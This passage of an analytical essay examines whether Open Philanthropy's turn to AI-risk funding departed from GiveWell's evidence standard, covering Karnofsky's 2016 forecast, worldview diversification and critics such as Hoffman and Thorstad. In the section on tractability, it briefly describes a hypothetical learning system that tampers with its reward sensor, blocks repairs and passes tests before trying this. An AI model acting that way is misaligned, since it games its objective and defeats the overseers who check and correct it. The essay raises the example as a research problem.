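A researcher who wrote a careful refutation of MIRI in 2012 would have gained very little, and Karnofsky later heard that some were afraid even to be seen discussing AI risk. Open Philanthropy's method gave him another reason to give little weight to researchers' silence. GiveWell explained in 2014 that institutions neglect global catastrophes partly because many of the people who would benefit from preventing them have not been born yet, and it treated this neglect as an opportunity. A funder who looks for neglected problems should therefore expect few authorities to have vouched for them.

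### When reception counts as evidence

Karnofsky's defenders can say that people outside a field often can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. He had tried to settle the matter on its merits, in an exchange with Tallinn that lasted more than a month. By the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as more than 99% sure that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of general AI. Karnofsky thought this was close enough to his position. Tallinn put the probability of that outcome below 10%, and probably below 1%. It makes sense to ask what specialists think when two people have both followed the reasoning and still disagree this widely.

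Yudkowsky's reply partly supported this. He wrote that judging which AI designs are safer takes skills that people acquire through years of study. If so, a charity evaluator could hardly decide the question by reading two essays. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky should listen to specialists in the problem, but those specialists worked at MIRI and were asking for donations, so Karnofsky had good reason to want another opinion. MIRI had also been slow to put its case in writing. Muehlhauser admitted this, including on the objection about tools, and Karnofsky quoted him in the critique.

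Karnofsky mentioned both praise from a public figure and failed attempts to refute the argument. The failed refutations deserve much more weight. A public figure's praise is almost no evidence that an argument is sound, but it is at least weak evidence when capable people who dislike the conclusion try to refute it and do poorly. Karnofsky was still relying on his own judgement, however, because he decided that the criticisms were not compelling.

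A funder can use Yudkowsky's test to decide whether to ignore the experts' silence, but not what to believe instead. If nobody gains by refuting MIRI, a bad argument from MIRI will go unchallenged as easily as a good one. Anyone with an unpopular theory can also claim that the authorities have no incentive to listen. Yudkowsky advised people who trust their own judgement to keep checking it by running experiments and placing bets, but arguments about a catastrophe that has never happened offer few chances for that kind of feedback.

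The rationalists' best complaint is therefore the simpler one that Karnofsky was slow to test his theory about why experts were silent, rather than that he was too deferential. He had reasons to doubt the theory by 2011 and could have tested it by asking a dozen experts, but his colleagues began to look into it systematically only in 2014. The delay suggests that he could have recognised AI risk as a cause a few years earlier. It doesn't show that he was wrong to turn down MIRI in 2012, because he had separate doubts about how well it was run, and he credited it with improving afterwards.

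Karnofsky wanted to change his mind faster next time, so he planned to read less into the absence of expert endorsements and give more weight to arguments that were getting significant attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. This would have led him to AI risk sooner. But giving weight to that attention still means judging an argument by who takes it seriously, and it offers little protection against a mistake that effective altruists share.

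## The case that the new standard is consistent with the old one

A funder can change its views on AI without changing how it decides what to fund. In Berger's view, Open Philanthropy kept GiveWell's goal and accepted weaker evidence only where nobody could run a trial.

Karnofsky's 2011 writing provides a good argument that the two standards are consistent. He said that a donor should trust an estimate according to its quality, however large the promised benefit. MIRI's supporters mostly answered by stressing how much was at stake, which by his reasoning did very little to strengthen their case. In May 2016 he published two posts that tried to improve the estimate instead.

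### A forecast of transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added more specific conditions so that people could later judge whether it had arrived. One was that AI could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Another was that AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. Transformative AI didn't have to be conscious or match people at everything, so there were more ways to build it than to build a machine with every human ability.

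He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness", and at least 1% with high robustness. He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%. The forecast sounds much less bold now than it did in 2016, but his standard has to be judged by the grounds he had then.

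He began with surveys of experts. In the one he found most useful, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date given for a 10% chance of this was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he suspected that most people had answered without much thought. Their dates might be too early if the participants were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they had overlooked how fast the field was growing.

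Trends helped even less. Computers might already have matched the processing power of a human brain, or might do so within 20 years, but having enough power doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program.

Karnofsky gave most weight to conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and all were early in their careers. Over several months they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three other young researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

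The forecast depended heavily on whether AI would need many specialised inventions or a few general ones. Recent progress in deep learning made the second possibility more plausible. On a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Related methods had improved speech recognition and helped a program beat one of the world's best Go players. The advisers' list of open problems was not clearly very long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough, and the group's combined views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

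He also considered the field's history of false alarms. Researchers had been too optimistic in at least one early period, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy would probably have believed them. But he found that researchers had mostly been cautious since the 1970s.

This was a serious inquiry, but its parts were less independent than they look, because the surveyed researchers and the advisers belonged to the same field. Karnofsky also said that the surveys and trends alone would not have justified his view, so the forecast relied heavily on six people and an unpublished list. Readers could check the surveys, but he wrote that to check the rest they would have to become experts or find technical advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

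### Why he did not consider it a Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky knew he had once dismissed arguments for working on AI as Pascal's muggings. He still held that a probability isn't reasonably high just because no one can prove it is tiny. He gave four reasons why his forecast was different, and the best was that his investigation could have produced a lower number.

If the advisers had listed more problems of more varied kinds, or had given longer odds, he would have lowered his estimate. He would also have reconsidered if the surveys had given much later dates, or if evidence had shown that computers were still decades away from the brain's processing power. Someone facing Yudkowsky's mugger has no comparable evidence to check.

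Karnofsky also thought he could tell a 10% probability apart from smaller ones. He saw no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same for a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. Without his investigation, he might have thought transformative AI was about as likely as either.

His other two reasons were that Open Philanthropy had explored nearly every angle available to it, and that he would probably need at least another six to twelve months of work to bring his estimate below 10%. These reasons are weaker because they show only that the figure was hard to improve, either because the forecast was good or because nobody had better information. He accepted that forecasting something so distant might be "an entirely futile exercise".

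Even the best reason is weaker than it first seems. Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI would have been a lower priority but probably still one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas. So the investigation could have changed how much effort AI received, but probably not whether it received any.

The 10% is also only the first step in valuing a grant. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and that a set of grants would reduce this danger by one part in a thousand. The chance that the grants prevent a catastrophe is

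0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000.

Only the first of these numbers is Karnofsky's. A result this small doesn't make the argument a Pascal's mugging, since the chance that a given year's asteroid search will save civilisation is also tiny, and astronomers can explain how they estimate it. But Karnofsky also needed support for the later steps of the argument.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

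Karnofsky tried to make this case in his second post, written while Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell. He expected AI to do much more good than harm, but he thought transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe if a dictator or terrorist misused it, or if a system pursued a badly specified goal in ways its designers hadn't foreseen. He guessed that the overall probability of a catastrophic accident was not high, because people would try to prevent one. He also worried about unemployment, but gave it less priority because it would probably develop gradually and other people were already studying it.

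Karnofsky considered AI risk highly neglected. The few organisations working on it mostly had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream researchers. Elon Musk had funded most of the Future of Life Institute's grants but was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think AI would change so much before it became dangerous that current technical work would be irrelevant. That concern mattered less if transformative AI might be only 20 years away, and his advisers had persuaded him that researchers could already start on some of the problems.

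One such problem arises in reinforcement learning. A program whose reward is its score in a video game learns to play well. A more capable system that isn't confined to a game might learn that it can get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then stopping anyone from repairing the sensor. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. The system might also pass every test beforehand, because it would not yet have learned enough to try tampering.

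Researchers can experiment on existing programs to begin looking for designs that avoid this. These experiments provide some of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing from MIRI's plans in 2012, although a method that works on a small program may fail on a much more powerful one.

He argued that this research would be worth supporting even if it proved useless, because funding it would increase the number of qualified people thinking about the risks. That may well be true, and he could cite earlier philanthropists who had helped new fields grow. But judging grants this way also makes failure harder to recognise, since almost any research grant adds somebody to a field.

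### Critics, reservations and the promised review

Karnofsky and his colleagues then sought conversations with AI researchers they didn't already know well, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. By the time he published the post, they had asked for 35 conversations and held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected and came away slightly more confident.

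The conversations are weak evidence in favour of the plan. Only a couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, but a few prominent people whom Karnofsky expected to be sceptical had declined to talk. If two of the 25 were strong sceptics, and the other ten would all have been sceptical too, the proportion would rise from 8% to 34%. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the subject. Their support suggests that specialists didn't find the plan absurd, but few of them could judge whether it was right.

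Karnofsky's second post also lists reservations. His forecast might be wrong, and his advisers and other effective altruists might have formed an echo chamber. AI laboratories might do all the necessary work without Open Philanthropy's help. Publicity might exaggerate the danger and lead to premature regulation. Preparing for something so distant might be futile, or catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent. GiveWell similarly tells readers which figures in its malaria estimate are most uncertain, although its readers can also replace a figure they doubt and redo the calculation.

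Karnofsky promised to review the decision formally in about a year, since it mainly put senior staff's time at risk. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, he reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million in AI grants, half of it to start a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote that staff felt "much better informed" and would continue as before, but could not yet point to any tangible impact. His account took up a few paragraphs of a report on the whole organisation and didn't revisit the reservations he had listed.

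In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky wrote that staff had completed a fuller internal review of the AI grants, covering their impact and the lessons learned, and might publish a summary. He did not give the review's findings there or in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. AI grants had risen to about $40 million in 2017, including $30 million for OpenAI.

The same annual reports contain better evidence that Open Philanthropy still respected evidence. It paid for and published long studies of assumptions behind its work in other causes. David Roodman examined whether releasing prisoners leads to more crime in the United States, and concluded that at typical margins the net effect was probably zero. Ajeya Cotra examined whether hens are better off outside cages, where their mortality can rise for a time, and concluded that they probably are. Either study could have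 undermined grants that Open Philanthropy was already making.

Open Philanthropy had no comparable public study of when transformative AI might arrive. Early in 2019, Karnofsky announced that staff would start investigating debatable beliefs in writing, and he gave the 2036 forecast as an example. Someone with GiveWell's habits would want to do this, but it came almost three years after the forecast had helped make AI a priority.

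### Different donors, different proof

GiveWell also had to convince casual donors, while Open Philanthropy had to convince a couple with billions of dollars and specialist staff. Karnofsky explained what this meant in practice at an event in December 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2018).

Karnofsky told the audience that a sceptical visitor to GiveWell's website would probably find an answer to any question there. He did not make the same claim about Open Philanthropy, and advised individual donors not to follow its grants unless they strongly trusted its people and approach. He noted that many of GiveWell's donors also rely on trust, but they know that somebody could check the details.

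On this account, the standard of evidence depends on who is giving the money. A funder that can spend months on a question can reasonably act on evidence it can't easily pass on to strangers. The argument fits AI less well. Tuna and Moskovitz relied on Karnofsky's judgement, and he relied on his advisers for the most important part of the forecast, so all three still depended on trust despite having more time and money than a casual donor.

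Karnofsky put the difference more strongly than Berger does, calling hits-based giving "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy. He also said nobody had yet shown hits-based giving to be better, and perhaps nobody ever would.

He acted on that doubt. Good Ventures gave GiveWell's top charities $75 million in 2017, and in January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to set aside about 10% of its available capital for "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. In 2023 GiveWell reported that Open Philanthropy's leaders still considered those recommendations a gold standard for donors.

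### A limit on speculative arguments

If expected value were the only rule, one speculative argument could determine how the whole budget was spent. Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why he would not allow this. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, about facts, morals and how to deal with uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving over others.

His clearest example was about chickens. He estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared 200 hens from cages per dollar. If this makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, or one cent per year. A year of human life cost about $100 through the Against Malaria Foundation. Someone who values the two equally should think the campaigns 10,000 times better, and someone who values a hen's year at 1% of a person's should think them 100 times better.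 Someone who thinks hens don't matter should give the campaigns nothing. No trial could settle which of these people is right.

Karnofsky's first argument for dividing the money was that each cause runs out of good opportunities. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten worldviews to choose from. One sum does X units of good under each of nine worldviews and 5X under the best one. The funder can then expect:

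- 2 × 5X = 10X from putting all ten sums into the best worldview
- 5X + 9X = 14X from putting one sum into each

But this only holds if the best worldview isn't too much better than the rest. If it is k times as good, concentrating the money yields 2kX and spreading it yields (k + 9)X, so spreading it does more good only when k is below nine. People who count all future generations may think work on AI is thousands of times better than work on malaria. If they are right, spreading the money does just over half as much good as concentrating it.

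Karnofsky didn't accept such ratios, and that is what really limits the claims of AI. He tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark", and referred readers to cluster thinking, his 2014 method of limiting how much any one uncertain argument can count. Some people told him to focus on the far future even if there was more than a 99% chance that the arguments for it were mistaken, because the stakes were so high. He objected that this left them no realistic way to change their minds.

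He had another argument for people who don't think different kinds of good can be compared at all. Before knowing which of them would be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever gets the money should support everyone's most important causes, up to the point where more money achieves much less. By the same guess about diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

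Spreading the money also gives a funder some chance to test its judgement. Karnofsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy backed ten very different long shots and none succeeded, this would be some evidence that it was doing something wrong. It would not be strong evidence, since ten good long shots can easily all fail. Success in helping hens would also be little evidence about its AI grants, because the only connection is that the same people chose both.

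Two weeks later, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) applied this caution to a real decision, whether Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's charities or save the money for something better. He imagined four separate ways a use five times as good might turn up, including a need for billions of dollars to reduce risks from AI or pandemics. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saved money would therefore be worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift to GiveWell's charities.

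He still recommended giving those charities $50 million. When unconventional work looked extremely cost-effective to him, he worried that he might be "misguided in a fundamental way". He did not think he could resolve that worry by putting a probability on it.

This is good evidence that Karnofsky didn't let expected value justify everything, but it also counts against the claim that expected value was always the goal. He gave money against his own best estimate, though he held that estimate very tentatively, and said that part of his reason was moral and unrelated to maximising results. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now accepts that the organisation will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". The continuity is easier to defend if GiveWell and Open Philanthropy shared a wish to do as much good as possible and a distrust of any single calculation of how to do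 it.

### Between the two extremes

Berger's later experience makes the gap between the two organisations look smaller. He writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had expected a "barbell" of very safe and very risky grants, but now finds excellent ones anywhere along the range.

One of his examples is housing. By the early 2010s, academics broadly agreed that zoning laws restricted building and raised rents, but few politicians treated reform as a priority. Open Philanthropy began funding the "Yes In My Backyard" movement in 2015. One grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who organised as a volunteer, to organise full-time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped pass a state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Research supported the claim that reform would help, and Open Philanthropy had to judge whether Hanlon could achieve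 it.

Most grants mix evidence and judgement in this way, and even GiveWell's malaria estimate includes some guesses. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy then differ largely in how many steps in the argument depend on judgement. GiveWell was also moving closer to Open Philanthropy's approach. Karnofsky said at the December 2017 event that GiveWell had started looking into advocacy and other riskier work.

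AI remains at the far end of Berger's range. His confidence in the middle of the range rests partly on other funders' long record in medical research and on Open Philanthropy's own results in housing. Neither gives him much evidence about preventing a catastrophe from a technology that did not exist when the grants began.

### Whether the goal rules anything out

Critics can accept all of this and still find the claim of consistency too easy to make, because a donor can defend almost any gift by its expected value. Someone could justify funding a perpetual motion machine by supposing that it has a one in a million chance of giving everyone free energy. If this donor shares GiveWell's goal, then the goal excludes very little, and GiveWell was excluding gifts mostly through its demand for proof.

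Coefficient Giving asks much the same question about itself, and answers that it tests a grant's importance, its goals, the people involved and the worst that could happen. The perpetual motion machine would fail several of these tests. Open Philanthropy also passed over causes it thought important. Karnofsky said at the 2017 event that it had looked for somebody to improve how governments fund science, found nobody suitable and given no money. He also called one grant a failure. It funded a scheme to help Haitian farm workers get American visas, which recruited fewer people than he had hoped.

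*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes a more direct test, which is to count the successes among Open Philanthropy's grants. Its author offered $1,500 for the work. Such a count could show whether the approach as a whole was working, provided that people could tell which grants were hits.

GiveWell would have had little choice but to stop recommending malaria nets if the trials had shown that they didn't work. Karnofsky said which findings would lower his AI forecast, but neither of his May 2016 posts names a result that would lead Open Philanthropy to stop making its AI grants.

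## The case that the evidence standard was abandoned

Ben Hoffman (2017), in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, complained that Open Philanthropy kept asking for more trust without showing what it had achieved. Hoffman, who used to work for GiveWell, compared the effective altruism movement to a three-year-old whose parents had given her a sticker chart for good behaviour. One morning she covered the whole chart in stickers and seemed to think they would be proud. He could not find "any objective track record of benefits".

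Hoffman's main argument is about trust. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, has argued against using enormous stakes to make up for weak evidence. Two further arguments draw mostly on Karnofsky's own writing about the rules he had set aside and the evidence he could not share.

### How a mistaken funder would find out

The rules Karnofsky set aside in 2016, such as requiring trials and expert agreement, are also how a funder usually learns that it is wrong.

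Suppose a funder thinks a project is 80% likely to be sound. A trial then finds no effect, a result the funder would expect from 10% of sound projects and 90% of useless ones. The funder's confidence should fall to about 31%. Now suppose that, instead of a trial, the funder has only the opinion of outsiders, who are expected to object to 80% of sound but unconventional projects and 95% of useless ones. If they object, the funder's confidence should fall only to about 77%. Karnofsky had said in advance that outsiders would often disapprove, so he could learn very little from their disapproval.

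Hoffman thought funders should audit their results. He quoted the blogger Daniel Davies, who wrote that companies that never check how finished projects turned out "tend to get exactly the forecasts and projects that they deserve". Hoffman conceded that waiting for audits would slow funding for good programmes, but expected that without audits most of the money would go to worthless programmes.

People can also misread the results they get. In 2013 the Bank of Japan loosened the monetary policy that Yudkowsky had criticised. He considered himself vindicated because output grew by 2.3% after what he described as a period of decline. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics: (Part 6: Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence)*, cites Matthew Barnett, who checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession. Barnett saw no clear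 change in the trend afterwards. Even Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, thought Yudkowsky's estimate of trillions of dollars in losses was too high. Yudkowsky may have been right about the policy, but he treated one year's growth as confirmation, and Barnett could challenge him only because Japan publishes its economic statistics.

Karnofsky's defenders can answer that a funder can act without proof and still learn from the results. Coefficient Giving now names both successes and failures among its bets. In 2017 it began funding the biochemist David Baker, who wanted to design proteins using machine learning methods that were then unproven. His tools helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also funded work on gene drives, which could spread a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria but haven't yet saved any lives. After COVID-19 its grantees pushed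 for more spending on pandemic preparedness, but most of the money never came.

Nobody needed a trial to recognise these outcomes. A run of failures can also be informative. Suppose you are 80% sure that each of a funder's grants has a 10% chance of success, and 20% sure that none can succeed. Ten independent failures should reduce your confidence in the 10% chance to 58%, and fifty should reduce it to about 2%.

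This is a good answer for the protein and mosquito grants. Coefficient Giving chose which examples to publish, but anyone can verify a Nobel Prize. The answer is weak for a grant meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a world without a catastrophe may look the same whether or not the grant helped. A funder that was wrong about such grants could therefore keep making them for decades.

### Evidence that outsiders could not check

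Karnofsky wrote that even publishing his advisers' list of unsolved problems in AI would not be enough for readers to check his forecast. They would still struggle to tell whether the advisers had chosen the right problems, or how soon anyone might solve them.

He relied on what he had learned about the advisers by spending a great deal of time with them. He believed they were among the stronger researchers in their fields, would notice important work by others, and told him accurately which opinions their colleagues shared. Readers without that experience would have to "form their own high-trust relationships with technical advisors" or become experts.

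Hoffman accepted that insiders may know things that are hard to pass on, but he thought outsiders should at some point stop extending trust and wait for results. He wrote that people who believed in working on AI risk should argue for it directly, and that "if you can't directly persuade people, then maybe you're wrong". He also thought they should teach their audience any background needed to follow the argument.

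Karnofsky had considered a more demanding test. Ideally, he thought, leading researchers from many branches of AI would discuss the question at length and then make forecasts, perhaps by the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. He doubted they would make the time, and thought the process might take years if they did.

*EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) proposes paid expert review, which would be easier to arrange. Its author thinks the world is "open to being persuaded" by effective altruists who are willing to "play ball". In 2016, paid reviewers could have read the advisers' list in confidence and reported whether it supported a 10% forecast. Thorstad, commenting on a forum for effective altruists, asks what the response would be if such reviews were negative. The question is fair because a funder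 could pay for a review and then ignore it.

Private evidence can still be good evidence, and some people who have seen effective altruists at work vouch for them. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger recalls wondering whether anyone had vetted the case for AI risk carefully, then growing "increasingly impressed" after getting to know the movement's leaders. The blogger may be right about them, but a reader who hasn't met them learns only that the blogger was impressed, which doesn't help the reader check the case.

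Karnofsky later did more to meet the objection. In 2021 he told Klein that a team at Open Philanthropy had spent several years looking for weak points in the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history. He had also started a blog, *Cold Takes*, to set out the argument in public, partly so that others could show him where he was wrong. This was much closer to GiveWell's practice, but it came five years after he made AI a priority.

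Karnofsky had evidence for his forecast, so the critics would be wrong to say that he simply stopped caring about evidence. But an evidence standard also determines who has to be convinced, and on this point the critics are right. GiveWell had designed its standard for donors who had never met anyone involved, and in 2016 those donors could not have checked the most important part of the case for AI.

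### Trust as a loan

Hoffman called the pattern that worried him a confidence game. In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the payments persuade more people to invest even though no business is earning anything. Hoffman thought that a reputation for doing good could grow in the same way, if people's trust in an organisation became the reason to trust it more. He didn't accuse anyone of stealing, and he described American Social Security as a kind of Ponzi scheme that many people are glad to have. He also described Open Philanthropy more politely, as a venture that relied on "increasing amounts of leverage".

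In his account, GiveWell earned its reputation by judging charities on evidence. It then relied on that reputation when GiveWell Labs moved into fields where donors had to trust the staff's judgement more. Open Philanthropy relied on the same reputation in 2017, when it made a grant to gain influence over OpenAI.

Hoffman didn't think GiveWell had repaid even the original loan. GiveWell measured its own impact by visits to its website and the money it moved to charities, neither of which is a benefit to poor people. One of its early top charities, VillageReach, helped Mozambique get vaccines to clinics, and GiveWell estimated it could save a life for $1,000. VillageReach received over $2 million on GiveWell's advice, enough to save more than 2,000 lives at that price.

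GiveWell withdrew its recommendation of VillageReach in late 2011, saying that the project had limited room for more funding. When Hoffman later asked about a retrospective, GiveWell replied that it had not prioritized one because it had found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt its own conclusions about the original pilot. Hoffman thought nobody would guess this from GiveWell's public page. GiveWell also still counted the donations to VillageReach in its total of money moved.

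MacAskill suggested in 2012 that GiveWell hire two leading development economists to review its recommendations independently. GiveWell instead stopped its external reviews in August 2013, saying it intended to resume them eventually. It also decided not to track malaria cases in the areas where the Against Malaria Foundation gave out nets, because the data were too poor. A commenter on Hoffman's essay asked why he wouldn't accept that some results are too hard or too expensive to measure. That defence is reasonable for nets, since trials had already measured their effect and the charity checked that people used them, but it is weaker for VillageReach, where GiveWell had come to doubt the original evidence.

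These complaints also make it harder to say that Karnofsky abandoned a standard in 2016, because if GiveWell had never compared its predictions with results, it had less of a standard to abandon. Hoffman could find these gaps only because GiveWell published so much. In a forum discussion, he called this openness a "huge public service", because it lets people find GiveWell's sources. Nobody could examine the advisers' list of AI problems in the same way, because it was unpublished.

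In another exchange below Hoffman's essay, a commenter argued that Tuna and Moskovitz soon had better reasons than reputation to trust GiveWell, just as you might first try a restaurant because of its reviews but go back because you liked the food. Hoffman replied that a diner knows whether the meal was good, while a donor who follows bad advice about a charity may never find out. The commenter answered that Good Ventures could question the staff and evaluate most grants within about two years, so it would know how well it was doing before it had spent a tenth of what it planned to give.

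Two years may be enough to see whether a campaign is winning, but not whether AI research has made anyone safer. Even so, the commenter had a good answer to the charge that the couple trusted Open Philanthropy only because of its reputation.

Small donors had much less information. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill ran, launched four EA Funds to let people leave the choice of grants to a manager. Hassenfeld managed one, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy another, and Beckstead the other two. Giving What We Can, which had begun by asking people to give to the world's poorest, recommended the funds on its website as "the highest impact option for donors", and later changed "donors" to "most donors". Hoffman objected that nobody could know this, and noted that GiveWell had avoided claiming it about its own charities.

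Alexander Gordon-Brown defended Giving What We Can in another comment. He pointed out that it had removed global poverty from the wording of its pledge in December 2014, and he thought most members' donations still went to poverty charities. This answers the complaint that a pledge made for one cause led to donations to another, but it doesn't give small donors a better way to judge a fund manager.

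The Centre for Effective Altruism was more to blame for this than Karnofsky. He had already warned in his 2016 post for Open Philanthropy that its write-ups would often not convince a stranger. Two months after Hoffman's essay, Open Philanthropy formally separated from GiveWell, partly to prevent this kind of confusion.

### Enormous stakes and weak evidence

A funder who multiplies probability by value will accept worse odds when the prize is bigger. Karnofsky's safe grant, which certainly prevents 500 deaths for $1 million, shows how quickly the required odds fall:

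| Deaths a $1 million grant might prevent | Chance of success needed to match the safe grant |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| 10⁵² | 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

Research can help you tell a 1 in 10 chance from a 1 in 100 chance, but nobody has evidence good enough to tell 1 in 16 million from 1 in 16 billion for an event that has never happened. Towards the bottom of the table, almost any project will pass if its supporters claim a large enough benefit.

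The last row is meant seriously. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people might live good lives in the future. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes a passage in which the same blogger supposes that this number has only a 0.01% chance of being right. That still leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ of them.

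The gambit in Thorstad's title is to answer doubts about a claim by giving it a small probability instead of offering more evidence. He objects that anyone can do this. A rival could imagine a dictator named Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time, and give that story a small probability too. The probabilities of incompatible stories can add up to no more than one, so most of them must be tiny. Thorstad would give less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever.

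He adds that repeating the gambit quickly shrinks the expected value. Giving one doubtful claim a 1% chance of being true divides it by 100, and doing so for twelve independent claims divides it by 10²⁴.

One claim that needs support is that the danger of extinction will soon pass. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, illustrates this with a model in which humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and every century it survives has the same value v. The expected value of the future is then

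v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk per century, r, is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If a century is worth v, survival is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century, however high the risk was. An astronomical gain requires assuming that the risk will fall very low and stay there for an extremely long time.

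Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad also criticises, replied below the post that people disagree about which claims are implausible. He said Thorstad seemed to rule out interstellar colonisation for the next two thousand years, which he found far too confident. He saw no reason for only one side to have to defend its starting assumptions. He is right that a very low probability needs defending too. But a funder still has to choose among many dramatic possibilities, and it can't do that sensibly without comparing the evidence for each.

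Thorstad's post is about Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog, not Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky has rejected similar reasoning. He told Klein that people sometimes decide something would be a huge deal, notice that it is at least 1% likely, and conclude that they should think about nothing else, which he considered dogmatic. In his 2016 forecast, he tried to give the kind of direct argument that Thorstad asks for.

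It is less clear whether he provided enough. Thorstad counts ambitious expectations about AI among the claims that need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky had agreed in 2016 that forecasts of transformative AI should face a "reasonably high burden of argumentation", but pointed out that two transitions on this scale had occurred in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300. Two in 10,000 years is about 0.4% for any 20-year period, and one in 300 years is about 7%. Both are below his 10%, so he also needed the surveys, which he distrusted, and the advisers, whose reasoning he could not fully share.

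AI safety did not take up most of Open Philanthropy's budget, though. Klein quoted a 2018 update in which Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for work on the long-term future. By the time it changed its name in 2025, AI safety had received roughly a ninth of all its grants. Karnofsky also told Klein that he was looking for work better than GiveWell's top charities and finding it "surprisingly hard", so he was still using GiveWell's results as a benchmark.

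But a limit on total spending doesn't set a minimum return for each AI grant. In global health, Coefficient Giving raised its bar from benefits worth about 100 times the money spent to about 1,000 times, largely because GiveWell kept finding more and better opportunities. Staff can reject a health grant because its estimated return is too low, but they have no equivalent figure for AI. Karnofsky had also written that AI would probably have been a focus area even without the 10% forecast. That is hard to explain unless high stakes made up for a lower probability, so this argument succeeds in part.

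### Critics who reject the bets and critics who want tests

*The sad decline of effective altruism* comes closest to rejecting speculative giving altogether. Its author discovered the movement in the late 2000s, when it told people in rich countries to give to the world's poorest and to choose charities carefully. The author thinks the movement has since "lost years chasing dead-end ideas".

Leif Wenar's Wired essay *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) attacks the movement as a whole. It appeared as Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent effective altruist, faced prison for fraud. Wenar proposes to put Bankman-Fried's philosophy on trial too, and advises anyone who meets an effective altruist to "ask them how many people they've killed". The question is about harm and applies to malaria nets as much as to AI research. A funder that had fully kept GiveWell's standard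 would still have to answer it, so it doesn't help settle whether Karnofsky abandoned that standard.

Thorstad would also like the money to go elsewhere. He told Haimes in an interview that he wants people to spend more time and money on the most pressing problems "affecting the world today". But he ends his 2025 post by asking for "more and better direct arguments" about the long-term future, so a good enough argument might persuade him.

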